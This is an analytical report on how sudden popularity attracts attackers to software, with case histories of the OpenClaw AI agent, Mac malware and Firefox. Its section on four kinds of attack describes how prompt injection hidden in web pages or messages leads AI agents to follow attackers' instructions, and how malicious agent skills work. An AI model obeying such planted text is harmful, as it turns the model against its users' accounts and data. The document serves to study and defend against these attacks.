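# How sudden popularity draws attackers to AI tools, and how soon defences must be ready

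## Why attackers follow users, and how to measure the delay

Most people who attack software want money, and they tend to choose products that many people use. For about two decades, Microsoft Windows drew most of the world's malware (malicious software), while the Mac, with a small share of the market, drew little. Attackers now have the same reason to target AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a browser, files, accounts or a command line. Some agents have gained a mass following within weeks of first becoming known, which leaves their makers little time to build protections.

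Attackers were already targeting OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its user's own computer, when its developer announced how popular it had become. On 30 January 2026, Peter Steinberger wrote that it had over 100,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub and had drawn 2 million visitors in a single week (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *OpenClaw (Formerly Moltbot)*). OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) dates the earliest malicious extension it found for OpenClaw to 27 January, three days before that announcement.

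The attack delay is the time from the popularity surge, the short period in which a product's use multiplies, to the first malicious item made for that product. The defence build time is the time from the decision to build a protection until most users have it. If the makers decide only when the surge comes, and the build time is longer than the attack delay, users are exposed for the difference between the two.

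The subject here is attacks on the users of a popular AI tool. Criminals can also use the tool themselves, to write malware or fraudulent messages aimed at anybody, but their use of AI is relevant here only where it makes attacks on the tool's users cheaper.

### An attack as an investment

In 2012, when malware spread widely among Macs, Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, called writing malware for a particular operating system an investment, since attackers must learn new skills and acquire new software before they earn anything (*Big Mac Attack*, Scientific American). Herley writes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that the average gain from a financially motivated attack must exceed the cost. The average must include failed attempts, and the cost must include finding victims and turning access into money.

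Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, write the value of an attack as the profit per exploit times the number of people affected, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit. It helps to split the number affected into two parts and to widen the cost term so that it covers attacks that need no flaw:

return = (users within reach × chance that one falls victim × value per victim) − cost of preparing the attack

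In a hypothetical example, an attacker spends $1,000 preparing a malicious extension, one user in a thousand installs it, and each victim yields $20. The expected yield is therefore two cents per user within reach. The attack loses $900 if the tool has 5,000 users and makes a profit of $1,000 if it has 100,000. The break-even point is the cost of preparation divided by the expected yield per user, which here is 50,000 users.

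The break-even point is higher when attackers have other targets to choose from. If the same $1,000 of effort would earn a return of $5,000 from a rival product, the new agent becomes the better target only above 300,000 users. *Malware and Market Share* (Arce, 2016) models this choice between two platforms, with the attacker's payoff from each equal to the platform's market share times the chance that an attack on it works. By this reasoning, a small product can see few attacks for years even when it is easy to attack, which is one explanation for why Macs had so few attacks for so long.

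Popularity mainly increases the first term, the number of users within reach. The cost of an attack rises more slowly. Carlini and colleagues point out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs much less than one for a program with 10,000,000, but not a thousand times less. Herley calls an attack scalable when doubling the number of targets adds very little to its cost, as with phishing and self-spreading viruses. A surge may also make a given user more likely to fall victim, since newcomers do not yet know which website or publisher is genuine, but this effect is harder to measure.

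A victim's value to an attacker depends more on what the product can reach than on how popular it is, and agents stand out for how much they can reach. OpenClaw needs passwords, API secrets (keys that give programs access to online services), browser cookies and all the files on the system to work as designed, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026). But Herley argues persuasively that access can be very hard to turn into money. Banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief with a stolen bank password must also recruit someone to pass the money on. At the prices Herley cites, buyers paid $100 to $180 for a thousand infected machines in developed markets, or less than 20 cents each. The early malicious extensions for OpenClaw probably targeted cryptocurrency wallets and exchange keys because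 the owner usually has no bank to reverse the payment.

Criminals' own use of AI affects the cost term. Carlini and colleagues argued in May 2025 that language models would cut the cost of finding simple flaws enough to make products with only thousands of users worth attacking. In the worked example, a fall in cost from $1,000 to $100 lowers the break-even point from 50,000 users to 5,000. Events in 2026 fit the prediction. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, reported an attack on LMDeploy, a tool for running AI models on a server, which had just 7,798 GitHub stars. It also described a pattern of attacks on AI infrastructure within hours of a flaw's publication "regardless of the size or extent of their install base". The company told The Hacker News (2026) that generative AI is speeding up the step from published flaw to working exploit. Speed alone does not prove that the attackers used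 AI. But if Sysdig is right about the pattern, a small user base no longer gives much protection against some attacks, and popularity explains less than it did about which tools are attacked.

### Four kinds of attack

A counterfeit is a fake copy of a popular product, made to infect or defraud people who are looking for the real one. The attacker needs only a web page, a way to bring visitors to it, and malware to install, so even a product with no security flaws can be counterfeited. The malware is commonly an infostealer, which copies passwords, keys and wallets from a device and sends them to the attacker. Attackers can rent infostealers. Kaspersky found counterfeits of the coding agent Claude Code, of OpenClaw and of the AI tool Doubao that carried Amatera, which its operators run as a service for other criminals. When the malware already exists, attackers only have to create the fake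 product, which they can do quickly. Trend Micro found that attackers were circulating a fake Claude Code with existing malware within 24 hours of a leak of the real product's source code.

Malicious add-ons take a little more effort. An add-on is a third-party extension to a product, often called a skill when it is for an AI agent. The attacker has to write something that looks useful and get it into a store where users will find it. OpenSourceMalware notes that the early OpenClaw campaign "required no technical exploits" because the add-ons' instructions told users to install an extra tool, which was the malware. This takes little effort when the store doesn't review add-ons, so a product's makers can make such attacks harder by introducing review.

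Attacking a flaw in the product itself has traditionally taken a lot of effort, because someone has to find the flaw and write an exploit that works reliably on strangers' machines. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) studied how this up-front effort shapes attackers' behaviour, using two million attack signatures recorded by the security firm Symantec. Its model predicts that mass attackers will keep using an old exploit while it is still profitable, and the data support this. For about 800 days after an attack, a system was more likely to face a repeat of it than an attack on a new flaw. The researchers extracted the data in 2013, when people wrote exploits themselves, so the 800 days are better read as evidence of how heavy preparation affects attackers than as a forecast for AI agents.

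Prompt injection is text planted where an AI system will read it, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. Palo Alto Networks describes such text hidden in a web page the agent visits or in a forwarded "Good morning" message, and says an agent with lasting memory may act on it a week later. Writing the text takes almost no effort. It is harder to find wording that works on a given agent and its underlying model, place it where many agents will read it, and get something saleable out of an agent that obeys. Steinberger called prompt injection an "industry-wide unsolved problem", which means attackers do not have to wait for a maker's mistake. Add-ons can also carry prompt injections, and it makes sense to count these cases as add-ons, since that is how they reached the user.

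Because some kinds of attack take more resources than others, a product does not have a single attack delay. Counterfeits should come early and attacks on unpublished flaws late. Malicious add-ons should also come fairly early wherever a store accepts add-ons unchecked. Which attack counts as the first also depends on the kind being measured. Around the time of OpenClaw's first malicious add-ons, Tenable reported fake "Clawdbot Agent" extensions (named after OpenClaw's earlier name, Clawdbot) for the code editor VS Code, and swindlers who had seized the project's old account names to promote a fake cryptocurrency.

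### The milestones

To compare a browser with a video-call service or an AI agent, one needs the same events in each case.

| Milestone | What marks it | Common error |
|---|---|---|
| Release | The first version open to the public | Starting the attack delay here |
| Popularity surge | Use multiplies within a short period | Treating stars, visits and users as one measure |
| First malicious item | The earliest counterfeit, add-on, exploit or planted text made for the product | Using the date of discovery for the date of appearance |
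| First confirmed victim | A documented infection or loss | Reading downloads as victims |
| Sustained campaign | Attackers keep producing new items after their exposure | Assuming that removal ended the attack |
| Defence in most users' hands | More than half of users have the protection | Using the date of the announcement |

An attack delay means little without its starting date and the measure used to set that date. Willison (2026) puts the first commit to OpenClaw, the first recorded piece of its code, at 25 November 2025. Attackers published an add-on nine weeks after that commit, but only days after the surge in popularity. The delay from the surge is more useful if attackers respond to users, since OpenClaw had few users to rob for most of those nine weeks. However, a surge has no exact date. Palo Alto Networks counted over 85,000 stars on 29 January, gained "in about a week", and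 Fortune (2026) gives more than 145,000 by early February. A star is a kind of bookmark, so none of these figures is a count of people running the software.

The first confirmed victim is often the hardest milestone to date. OpenSourceMalware attributes almost 7,000 downloads to one malicious publisher on OpenClaw's store, but some may have come from researchers or automated programs, and people who download an add-on may never follow its instructions. Sustained campaigns leave clearer evidence. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, found a server from the early OpenClaw campaign still delivering malware through new add-ons more than three months after its exposure. Duncan (2026), in *Possible ACR Stealer From Page Impersonating Claude*, reports reliably finding fake pages for Anthropic's Claude through search advertisements over several weeks that spring.

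The last milestone can come long after the maker's announcement. Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that patching 90% of vulnerable systems may take more than six months. Products that update themselves or run on the maker's servers can be patched much sooner.

### Advisories are not attacks

Security researchers also follow users, because finding a flaw in a famous product brings them more notice than finding one in an obscure product. A surge in popularity therefore tends to produce a burst of advisories (published notices of security flaws), whether or not any criminal has taken an interest. Researchers also demonstrate attacks during the same period. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, describes how the researcher Matvey Kukuy emailed an OpenClaw agent a message with a planted instruction, which the agent carried out at once. The test proved that prompt injection worked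 on OpenClaw, but it doesn't show when criminals first tried it.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has a test for exploitation that also works well for AI agents. For a flaw to enter CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Scanning, security research and proof-of-concept code do not qualify. Failed attempts do, and so do attacks on honeypots, decoy systems that defenders set up to be attacked. Meeting the test therefore shows that attackers have arrived, but not that they have used the flaw against real victims, which is the strict sense of "in the wild". Few flaws meet even this test. According to the security company Black Kite, more than 48,000 flaws were published in 2025 and attackers exploited roughly 800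 of them, under 2%. The true share is somewhat higher because some attacks go unnoticed, but the number of advisories is still a poor measure of the number of attacks.

Disclosing a flaw and exploiting it are separate events, but disclosure can lead to exploitation. In April 2026 Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit a flaw in marimo, an open-source programming notebook, 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory appeared. No exploit code was public, and the attacker had built an exploit from the advisory's description. For this kind of attack, it may be better to measure the delay from the advisory than from the surge in popularity, and a case history needs both dates.

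### Why vendors' counts need care

Much of the evidence on attacks comes from companies that sell protection against them. These companies often have the only data, and their dated samples can be excellent, but their totals are less reliable. Herley notes that widely circulated estimates of cybercrime losses have been wrong by orders of magnitude, and the first counts of malicious add-ons for AI agents have a similar weakness.

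Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, compared automated scanners across add-on stores and found that they flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of add-ons. Of the 27,111 add-ons that five scanners all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner and 33 by all five. The researchers then checked whether each of 2,887 flagged add-ons made sense as part of the software project around it, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That figure is not the true share of add-ons that are malicious, because the sample left out ClawHub, OpenClaw's own store and the site of the best-known campaign, and because a careful attacker could build an innocent-looking project around a malicious add-on.

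Simple arithmetic explains much of the disagreement. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) reports a test in which a Cisco scanner caught 73 of 80 malicious add-ons but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Suppose a store holds 10,000 add-ons, 100 of them malicious. At those rates, the scanner would flag about 91 malicious add-ons and about 5,400 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in sixty would be correct. Scanners also miss malicious add-ons. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that 24.3% of the add-ons that ClawHub's own review judged malicious had set off no scanner. The review had relied on evidence such as where the add-on came from.

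Confirmed cases are far fewer but are stronger evidence. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 157 malicious add-ons in a collection of more than 94,000, each with evidence from its behaviour when run. Even a confirmed total can mislead about the number of attackers, since one account published 354 of the 386 malicious add-ons in OpenSourceMalware's main count, many of them near-identical copies. The date of the first malicious item is more reliable than any of these totals because it depends on one confirmed case, and a more thorough search can only move it earlier.

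## The market share at which malware reached the Mac

For most of the 2000s, the Mac was the standard example of a product with too few users to attract criminals. When the security company Sophos listed the malware its monitoring stations detected most often in the first half of 2006, every item was for Windows, according to Virus Bulletin's *Great Mac debate* (2006). Security experts kept warning that criminals would target the Mac as it gained users, but they rarely said how many users it would take. O'Donnell (2008), a researcher at the security company Cloudmark, used game theory to estimate that Macs would become worth attacking when they made up about one computer in six.

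### O'Donnell's threshold

Andy Greenberg set out the equation in a Forbes article of April 2012, of which MacSurfer has the text. O'Donnell assumed that all Windows users run antivirus software, that no Mac users do, and that the software stops 80% of new malware. Let f be the share of computers that are not Macs, and v the value of an infected computer to the attacker. Someone who attacks Windows reaches a share f of all computers and succeeds on a fifth of them, which yields (1 − 0.8)fv. Someone who attacks Macs reaches the remaining 1 − f and succeeds every time, which yields (1 − f)v. The two yields are equal when

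(1 − 0.8)f = 1 − f

This gives f = 5/6, so the Mac's share at the threshold is 1/6, or 16.7%. The value v cancels because O'Donnell assumed that a Mac and a PC are worth the same.

For any detection rate d, the threshold is (1 − d)/(2 − d). It depends heavily on d because attackers care about the share of attacks that get through. Raising detection from 80% to 90% halves that share and nearly halves the threshold.

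| Share of attacks that antivirus stops | Mac share at which attackers should switch |
|---|---|
| 80% (O'Donnell's assumption) | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 93.1% (worst product in a March 2012 test) | 6.5% |
| 95% | 4.8% |
| 99.7% (best product in the same test) | 0.3% |

The test results are from the antivirus auditor AV-Comparatives, and Greenberg used the lower one to argue that the Mac had passed the threshold years before. (An article from about May 2011, Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious*, has O'Donnell putting the threshold at about 6% for a detection rate of 90%, but the equation gives 9.1%.)

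The assumption that every Windows user has antivirus software, by contrast, lowers the threshold. If a quarter of Windows users had none and the rest had software that stopped 93% of attacks, about 30% of attacks on Windows would succeed, and the Mac would need a 23% share before it became the better target. Reasonable inputs in 2008 could therefore have supported a threshold of either 6% or 23%. The equation helps identify which quantities matter, but it is a poor way to predict when attackers would turn to the Mac.

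### From MacSweeper to Flashback

Criminals were trying to make money from Mac users before O'Donnell's paper came out. In January 2008 the security company F-Secure described MacSweeper, a program that claimed to find privacy problems on a Mac and charged for removing them. It was a crude adaptation of a Windows scam. When someone visited its website on a PC and clicked "Scan", the site reported problems in folders that exist only on Macs. In *Mac Malware Arrives with Market Share Gains*, Naraine (2008) took MacSweeper as confirmation that the Mac had reached its tipping point.

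That was premature. In March 2009, Risky Business' *Malware to Bite Apple in 2009* noted that the long-awaited malware had never shown up, although by 2008 the number of flaws disclosed in the Mac's operating system rivalled the number in Windows. Engadget's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* recounts how the blogger John Gruber later collected failed predictions of a Mac malware wave going back to 2004. The Mac had flaws and a few criminals were already targeting it, but no wave followed for another two years.

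On 4 May 2011, *Is Mac under a virus attack?* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2011) described a fake antivirus program called Mac Defender, which Engadget reported had stolen some users' credit card details. In the same weeks, criminals began selling a kit called Weyland-Yutani Bot, which let people who could not program make password-stealing web pages aimed at Mac browsers. Peter Kruse of the security firm CSIS called it the first kit of its kind for the Mac. A kit matters more than another single piece of malware because once its author has learned the platform, buyers don't have to. O'Donnell told Computerwoche that people were "testing the waters".

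The large outbreak came a year later. Flashback first appeared in September 2011, according to Kaspersky (2012). At first its operators had to trick people into installing it, typically by disguising it as an update to Adobe's Flash Player. In February 2012 they started to use flaws in Java, a system for running programs on many kinds of computer, so that visiting a web page carrying the attack was enough to infect a Mac. On 16 March they switched to a newer Java flaw. By 4 April, Doctor Web (2012) had counted more than 550,000 infected Macs.

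This count was unusually good evidence because Doctor Web's analysts had redirected the infected machines' traffic to their own servers, and each machine sent a unique identifier. The analysts raised their count to 600,000 later the same day. Kaspersky's researchers, who registered some of the control addresses, also counted more than 600,000 machines and judged that 98% of them were probably Macs. Greenberg gives 700,000 at the peak, as does Rik Farrow in ;login: (2012), the magazine of the computing association USENIX. About one Mac in a hundred was infected, according to MacSurfer's *Second source confirms*.

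Krebs on Security (2012) reported that criminals had recently begun infecting Windows users by adding the newer Java flaw to exploit kits, which are ready-made packages for attacking visitors to a web page. Because Java ran on both systems, Flashback's operators could reuse much of that work to attack Macs. O'Donnell's equation leaves out the effort of switching to a new platform. Including it would normally raise the threshold, but in this case the effort was unusually small.

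Apple also helped the attackers by patching slowly. It distributed its own version of Java, so Mac users had to wait for Apple after Oracle, Java's maker, had fixed a flaw. Securelist's *OS X Mass Exploitation* dates Oracle's fix for the newer flaw to 15 February 2012, the first attacks to 10 March and Apple's fix to 3 April. Mac users waited 48 days for Apple's patch, and attackers were using the flaw for the last 24 of them. Kaspersky's press release gave the delay as three months, which does not fit these dates. An earlier Java flaw that Flashback also used had stayed open on Macs for more than five months after the original fix.

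Flashback earned little for its size. It made money by hijacking Google searches and sending users to pages the operators chose. Symantec first estimated the income at $10,000 a day, then cut this to about $14,000 for three weeks, because only 2% of the infected Macs had received the hijacking component (iTnews' *Mac Flashback made $600, not $10k a day*). That is roughly two cents per infected Mac. If all the infected Macs had received the component and each had earned as much as those 2%, the total would have been about $700,000 in those three weeks.

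### Was the Mac's share 11% or 5%?

Greenberg and Farrow both put the Mac's share at the time of Flashback at about 11%, well short of O'Donnell's 16.7%. Securelist's article gives "over 5%", which would make the gap much larger. The 11% and 5% figures probably measure different markets. Greenberg gives no source for the 11%, but it is close to the research firm Gartner's figures for Apple's share of US computer shipments, which were 12.9% in the third quarter of 2011 and 10.6% in the first quarter of 2012 (MacRumors' *Apple Holds Third-Place Ranking Among U.S. PC Manufacturers in 1Q 2012* (2012)). The 5% matches Apple's share of worldwide sales, which an analyst at Needham & Co. put at 5.2% for the third quarter of 2011, a 15-year high (Los Angeles Times' *Apple’s worldwide share of PC market reaches 15-year high* (2011)).

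Both figures are shares of new sales, but an attacker cares about the computers people are using, and Macs often stay in use longer than PCs. Engadget cites the monitoring company Pingdom, which counted the operating systems used by visitors to popular websites in February 2011. The Mac's share was between 11.7% and 17.6% in the United States, Canada and several European countries.

American market share is more relevant to Flashback than worldwide share, because nearly all the victims were in four countries. Of the infected Macs that Doctor Web counted, 57% were in the United States and 20% in Canada, and Britain and Australia bring the total to 95%. This holds whether the operators chose these countries or simply found more Macs there. Measured by use in such countries, the Mac may have been close to O'Donnell's original threshold in 2011, so the forecast looks better than O'Donnell came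 to think.

O'Donnell's own explanation was that antivirus software had improved more than expected. The more attacks it stopped on Windows, he told Greenberg, the smaller the share at which Macs became worth attacking. This is plausible, but it means the outbreak can't confirm or refute the model. Under the equation, an outbreak at a Mac share of 11% implies a detection rate of 88%, and one at 5.2% implies 95%. Both rates are believable for 2012.

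A more basic difficulty is that the equation gives the market share at which a typical attacker would do better to leave Windows for the Mac. In 2011 and 2012, only a few groups moved to the Mac, and Windows still drew far more malware. That makes sense if criminals compete for the same Windows victims, because the first to attack a neglected platform faces little competition there. The first attackers should then arrive well before the Mac reaches the threshold, so the threshold is a late estimate for anyone preparing defences.

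### Arce's model, in which users can move too

O'Donnell took market share as given, but Arce's model lets users switch platforms in response to attacks, so security and market share affect each other.

Let s be the first platform's market share and a its vulnerability, meaning the chance that an attack on it succeeds. The rival has the share 1 − s and the vulnerability b. An attacker who targets the first platform expects as, but only if the users have chosen that platform, and in equilibrium they choose it with a frequency equal to its share. Share therefore counts twice, and the expected payoff is as². For the rival it is b(1 − s)². Attackers will spread their efforts over both platforms only if the two payoffs are equal:

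as² = b(1 − s)²

s/(1 − s) = √(b/a)

The left side of the second line is the first platform's market share relative to its rival's. Suppose attacks succeed 5% of the time on the first platform and 20% of the time on its rival. The rival is four times as vulnerable, and the square root of 4 is 2, so the first platform has twice the rival's share, or two thirds of the market. If both are equally secure, each has half.

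The formula describes the actual market badly. Arce cites shares of about 91% for Windows and 7.5% for the Mac in April 2016, a ratio of 12 to 1. For the formula to produce that ratio, Windows would have to be almost 150 times *less* vulnerable than the Mac, which nobody believes. People choose computers for their price, their software and what their employer provides, all of which the model leaves out. It is more useful for showing the direction of the effects. In O'Donnell's model, better defences on Windows drive attackers to the Mac. In Arce's, a platform that becomes more secure gains users, who then attract a larger share of the attacks. Both effects could be real, since attackers can change targets much faster than people replace their computers.

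Both models compare payoffs at given market shares, but neither includes how long attackers take to notice a change or prepare for it. The Mac's history doesn't fill this gap very well, because its growth was slow. Its share of sales rose from 7.4% in early 2009 to 9.7% in late 2010, according to Gartner figures reported by Engadget, so there was no surge from which to measure a delay before attacks. We can instead measure the time between the first swindles and the first mass infection, which was a little over four years from MacSweeper to Flashback.

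### Where popularity is not enough

Critics of the market-share explanation usually start with web servers. In 2001 the worms Code Red and Nimda spread through Microsoft's web server, IIS, although its competitor Apache ran more websites. In a discussion on a network operators' mailing list (NANOG, June 2012), a participant cited attacks on IIS to argue that attackers choose the easiest target that has enough users.

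The example is fair, with two reservations. It counts websites, but worms spread from machine to machine, and one server can host thousands of sites. The worms also did not need to make money, so they are weak evidence about people who attack for profit. The general point still holds, because a product with half the users but three times as vulnerable is still the better target. Scientific American likewise attributed the long run of attacks on Windows to its popularity and to Microsoft's early inattention to security.

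Another objection is that Apple computers had viruses long before they had many users. Viruses such as nVIR passed between Macs on floppy disks in the late 1980s, when the Mac's share was small. Accounts of Apple malware often begin earlier, with Elk Cloner, which spread around 1983 among users of the Apple II, one of the most popular home computers of its day (Infosecurity Magazine's *A (Very) Brief History of (Mac) Time…*). The people who wrote the Mac viruses mostly did so out of curiosity or for notoriety, so they didn't need enough victims to make a profit. The market-share argument applies to crime for profit, which became the main source of malware only later. Some people will still attack a new product because they want to be first, and they can do so when it has hardly any users.

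The comparison between iPhones and Android phones is the hardest for market share to explain. Another contributor to the NANOG discussion proposed it as a test, reasoning that if numbers were what mattered, malware should come to target the two systems about equally as phones replaced computers. Arce's figures for phones and tablets in 2016 are fairly close, at 41% for Android and 32% for Apple's iOS, but the amounts of malware were far apart. Android malware samples had already risen by 472% within months of July 2011, when anyone could publish an app for a $25 fee, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Android Malware*. Ten years later, Apple's software chief Craig Federighi testified that iOS had so far stayed ahead of the malware problem and that Android had not (Slashdot's *Craig Federighi Says the Mac Has An 'Unacceptable' Malware Problem*).

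Federighi was defending Apple's control over iPhone apps in court, so he had every reason to praise the iPhone. But he also admitted, against Apple's interest, that the Mac had more malware than the company found acceptable, and that single infections could reach hundreds of thousands of people. Apple makes both products, and far more people own iPhones than Macs. If the number of users determined how much malware a product attracts, the iPhone should have had the worse problem.

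The iPhone differs from the Mac in its design. In 2012, ;login: listed the protections that iOS applied to every app, including a sandbox (which keeps an app away from other apps' data), a requirement that apps be signed, and random placement of code in memory, which makes flaws harder to exploit. Apple also reviewed apps before it let them into its store, whereas Mac users could install software from anywhere. Apple had most of the iPhone's restrictions in place while the platform was still young, so attacks were already difficult by the time the iPhone had enough users to justify the effort. A popular product can therefore avoid mass infection, at least for a long time, if its protections are in place before it becomes popular.

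### How long Microsoft took

In a post at Financial Cryptography (2010), Ian Grigg argues that Microsoft ignored security through the 1990s because users did not demand it, and that this was good business. On this view, delaying security work until a real enemy appears makes economic sense, because work against an imagined enemy may be wasted. The argument is reasonable when considering only the company's own finances, but it assumes that the work can be done quickly once the enemy appears, and Microsoft's experience suggests that it can't.

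Bill Gates made security Microsoft's top priority in a memo on 15 January 2002, four months after Nimda. He told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with new features. The largest result for ordinary users was Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which Microsoft completed on 6 August 2004, almost 31 months after the memo. Among other changes, it switched on the built-in firewall by default and added protection against a common way of exploiting memory errors. The defence build time was longer than 31 months, because a large update takes months to spread.

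In August 2003, 19 months after the memo, the Blaster worm infected Windows XP machines through a network flaw. Microsoft had published a patch in July, but many people had not installed it. XP already contained a firewall that would have blocked the worm, but it was off on most machines. Rewriting code took up some of the 31 months and is inherently slow, but Microsoft could have turned the firewall on by default sooner, which would have protected many of Blaster's victims.

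The effort also changed attackers' methods more than the volume of their attacks. Using Symantec data from millions of Windows machines, Farrow wrote in 2012 that the new memory protections had done little to stem the flood of malware. Engadget observed that as Windows itself became harder to break into, most malware authors turned to tricking users into installing their software. Apple went through the same sequence faster. Within about a week of its late Java patch, it had released two more updates, and the first of its patches also removed Flashback. In July 2012, about 14 months after Mac Defender, it added Gatekeeper, which checks who made an app before letting it run.

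### Mac malware in 2025 and 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, Apple had 10.6% of worldwide computer shipments (Gartner, 2026), about twice its share when Flashback spread. That is still below O'Donnell's original threshold, yet criminals clearly consider the Mac worth attacking. Objective-See, a site that analyses Mac malware, reviewed the new families of 2025 and concluded that malware was growing along with the Mac's user base.

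The growth rate of Mac malware is harder to establish. Lastanao Miró, Carrillo-Mondéjar and Rodríguez, in *Characterizing tactics, techniques, and procedures in the macOS threat landscape*, assembled 57,636 samples of Mac malware from 2006 to 2024. Half of them first appeared in 2023 and another 28% in 2024. The increase is probably real, but its size depends on what people happened to upload to the public collections that supplied the samples. A tool that sorts malware by type classed 38,978 of the samples as potentially unwanted programs, a category that includes adware. Moonlock's *Mid-2026 macOS Threat Report* (2026) puts the rise during 2025 at 67% for new backdoor variants and 17% for infostealer variants. Moonlock sells Mac security software. The number of variants can also rise without an increase in victims, because criminals use automated tools to produce hundreds of slightly different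 copies.

Prices may be the better indicator, since buyers and sellers of malware have no interest in impressing the public. MacTech (2025), citing Moonlock's previous survey, reports that the rent for an entry-level Mac infostealer fell from $3,000 to $1,000 a month. At the lower price, an attacker needs a third as many victims to cover the rent. Prices fell while campaigns increased, which suggests that sellers are competing, as they have long done in the market for Windows malware.

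Most of these attacks trick the user rather than break into the Mac. The leading method is ClickFix, in which a web page persuades visitors to paste a command into their own computer, often as a supposed fix for some fault. Sophos' *Why AMOS matters* describes a customer who infected a Mac this way with AMOS, one of the best-known Mac infostealers. Chawake (2026), in *Mac malware increasingly works by tricking you, not hacking macOS*, reports the same tendency from a November 2026 study by the security company Bitdefender. Apple's checks on developers give limited protection. Sellers (2026), in *MacPaw releases ‘Mid-2026 macOS Threat Report’*, notes that over half of the malicious Mac programs in Moonlock's data carried a digital signature, and that 22% had a valid or recently revoked certificate from Apple. Removing the websites also has limited effect, since the operators of an infostealer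 called MacSync keep changing their addresses. Microsoft's *Hunting MacSync Stealer infrastructure through behavioral pivots* (2026) traced more than 30 of them.

Attackers now often run the same campaign against Windows and the Mac from the same servers, changing only the program that the victim downloads. O'Donnell's equation treats the two platforms as mutually exclusive choices, so it no longer applies when adding the Mac costs an attacker little more than the rent of an infostealer. The Mac's market share then matters less than the popularity of whatever the attackers use as bait. In Moonlock's ranking of the software that criminals imitated on the Mac in the first half of 2026, pirated Adobe programs came first and AI tools for developers second. Criminals have also spread Mac infostealers through add-ons for AI agents.

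## How attackers moved between web browsers

The Mac gained users too gradually to show how long attackers take to respond to a surge. Browsers are a better test because people can switch to a new one in minutes, for free. In November 2004 the Mozilla Foundation released version 1.0 of its Firefox browser, and many people switched to it to escape the spyware reaching them through Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Datamation, citing measurements by the firm WebSideStory, reported that Internet Explorer's share of US browser use fell from nearly 96% in June 2004 to 92% within weeks of Firefox's release. On 29 April 2005 Internet Explorer had 88.9% and Firefox 6.8%.

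Firefox's release and its surge came so close together that November 2004 can serve as the date of both.

### Many flaws, few attacks

In the second half of 2004, Symantec counted 21 flaws in Mozilla's browsers (Firefox and an older browser called Mozilla) and 13 in Internet Explorer, according to The Register's *Drive-by Trojans exploit browser flaws* (2005). Yet Symantec saw few attacks on Mozilla's users. Alfred Huger, a senior engineering director at Symantec, told IT World Canada that people who spread malware through browsers were "looking for the highest yield", and expected Mozilla's browsers to attract more of them as they gained users.

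The flaw counts were unreliable. In *Random Comments on the Symantec Internet Threat Report 2005*, Jericho (2005) searched another public database for the same six months and found 51 flaws in Internet Explorer and 53 in Mozilla's browsers. Six months later, Symantec put Internet Explorer's total for late 2004 at 31, according to CRN's *Symantec: Mozilla's Browsers Suffer Twice The Flaws Of Microsoft's IE*. With counts of 13, 31 and 51 for Internet Explorer in the same half-year, nobody could say which browser had more flaws. But Mozilla's browsers had plenty of flaws by every count, so a lack of flaws can't explain why criminals left Firefox alone.

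### Twenty months to the first data thief

Sellers of adware, which forces advertisements on people, were the first attackers to take an interest in Firefox. In March 2005, when Firefox had just passed 25 million downloads, Sunbelt Software's *Spyware, Adware, & Mozilla Firefox* (2005) described several unwanted programs that already reached computers through Mozilla's browsers. Song lyrics websites had installed one of them, Bridge, as a Firefox add-on during 2004. Software from a company called iDownload checked whether a computer had Firefox and, if so, installed an add-on made for it. These programs didn't need a flaw in the browser. Firefox asked users for permission, but its prompt gave even less information about the software than Internet Explorer's old one had, and some users clicked "Install Now". Sunbelt said such cases were few and not widespread.

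Malware that stole data took much longer to appear. Hayashi (2006), in *fortune fox hunter*, names JS.Ffsniff, discovered in March 2006, as the first threat to target Firefox. The add-on emailed whatever the user typed into web forms to an address at a domain reserved for testing, so Hayashi concluded that it was only a demonstration. On 25 July 2006 Symantec received a report of Infostealer.Snifula, which was meant for real victims. It arrived through spam, posed as a well-known add-on called Numbered Links, and sent the contents of web forms to a site in Russia. It was probably the same program that McAfee, a rival security company, named FormSpy. iTnews' *Trojan claims to be Firefox extension, sends out personal info* quotes a McAfee researcher who called FormSpy the first mass-spammed trojan aimed specifically at Firefox.

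| First item of its kind for Firefox | Date | Delay from November 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Adware installed as an add-on | During 2004 | Under two months, if any |
| Adware that looked for Firefox | By March 2005 | About 4 months |
| Demonstration of data theft | March 2006 | About 16 months |
| Data theft from real users | 25 July 2006 | About 20 months |

For malware in the usual sense, the attack delay was about 20 months. By then, Firefox had passed 200 million downloads and 15% of US browser use (Patrizio, 2006, *Firefox Is Doing So Well It's Now A Malware Target*). O'Donnell expected attackers to turn to the Mac at a similar share, one computer in six, but the match is probably a coincidence, because O'Donnell's attacker had to choose one platform, whereas Snifula's author attacked both browsers at once.

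Symantec also had a version of Snifula that spied only on Internet Explorer and network traffic. Hayashi estimated from the time stamps in the two files that the author had added Firefox within 20 days, after which Snifula could target about 90% of web users. If Firefox made up about 15 points of that 90%, adding it increased the number of possible victims by a fifth. For most of the 20 months, therefore, attackers had not yet bothered to target Firefox, and a maker who waited for signs of preparation would have had very little warning.

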